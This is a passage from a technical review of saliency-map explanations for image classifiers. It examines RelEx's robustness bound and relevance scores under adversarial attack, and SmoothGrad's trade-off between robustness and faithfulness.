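*Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (Lim, Lee and Kim, 2021) derives a trade-off for a different kind of map. The method, RelEx, learns a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The network should still classify the image correctly from only the parts the mask selects, across many noisy copies of the image, but not from the rest. A penalty on ‖m‖₁, the sum of the mask's values, keeps the mask small.

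Let α be how far the image must move before the network no longer recognizes the class in the masked image. The theorem states that

α ≥ (1/‖m‖₁) · 2c / (‖Δg‖ + 2‖g‖)

Here g is the gradient of the class's log-probability for the masked image, and Δg is how much this gradient changes over the distance α. The margin c is the loss at which the prediction flips minus the loss on the masked original image. A smaller mask therefore guarantees more robustness if everything else stays the same.

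Lim and colleagues cite a second inequality to support their claim that accuracy grows with the size of the mask. But that inequality gives an upper limit on the loss, and the limit falls as the mask shrinks, so it doesn't support the claim. A mask that hides too much raises the loss on the original image, which lowers the margin c. The analysis also assumes that the loss is nearly quadratic around the image, which isn't true of a ReLU network at its kinks.

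To measure fidelity, Lim and colleagues combine two scores. Preservation is high if the class score survives when only the map's important pixels remain, and deletion is low if the score drops when they are gone. The relevance score is the harmonic mean of preservation and one minus deletion. They computed it on ImageNet photographs that an attacker had altered to change the prediction. For the weakest attack, the results were:

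| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | RelEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

RelEx has a built-in advantage on this score because its training objective rewards nearly the same two properties. The score may also favor smooth maps, since keeping only scattered pixels leaves a speckled image unlike anything in the training data. A high score also doesn't prove that a mask explains the decision. For 400 CIFAR-10 images of one class, RelEx found masks that gave a score close to 1 for each of the ten classes. A mask can therefore bring out evidence for a class that the network didn't predict, although Lim and colleagues present this result as a strength.

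The same experiments show that stability does not guarantee relevance. Measured by rank correlation, the older methods' maps were about as stable under attack as those of RelEx, but they were much less relevant.

Tan and Tian prove a trade-off for SmoothGrad. Combining a non-robust model with a smoothing kernel gives strictly more robust explanations, but these may be less faithful. They argue that this applies to any model, and they tested it with six explanation methods on four network architectures. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review, also warns that averaging can drastically reduce faithfulness, and cites Yeh and colleagues for the conditions under which it doesn't. Yeh and colleagues' result is compatible with Tan and Tian's because it shows only that some smoothing can help, not that more is always better.

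Lim and colleagues' relevance scores fit Tan and Tian's claim that a robust model avoids this trade-off. SmoothGrad scored six times as high as the plain gradient on the ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly lower than the plain gradient on the adversarially trained one, where averaging had less to remove.
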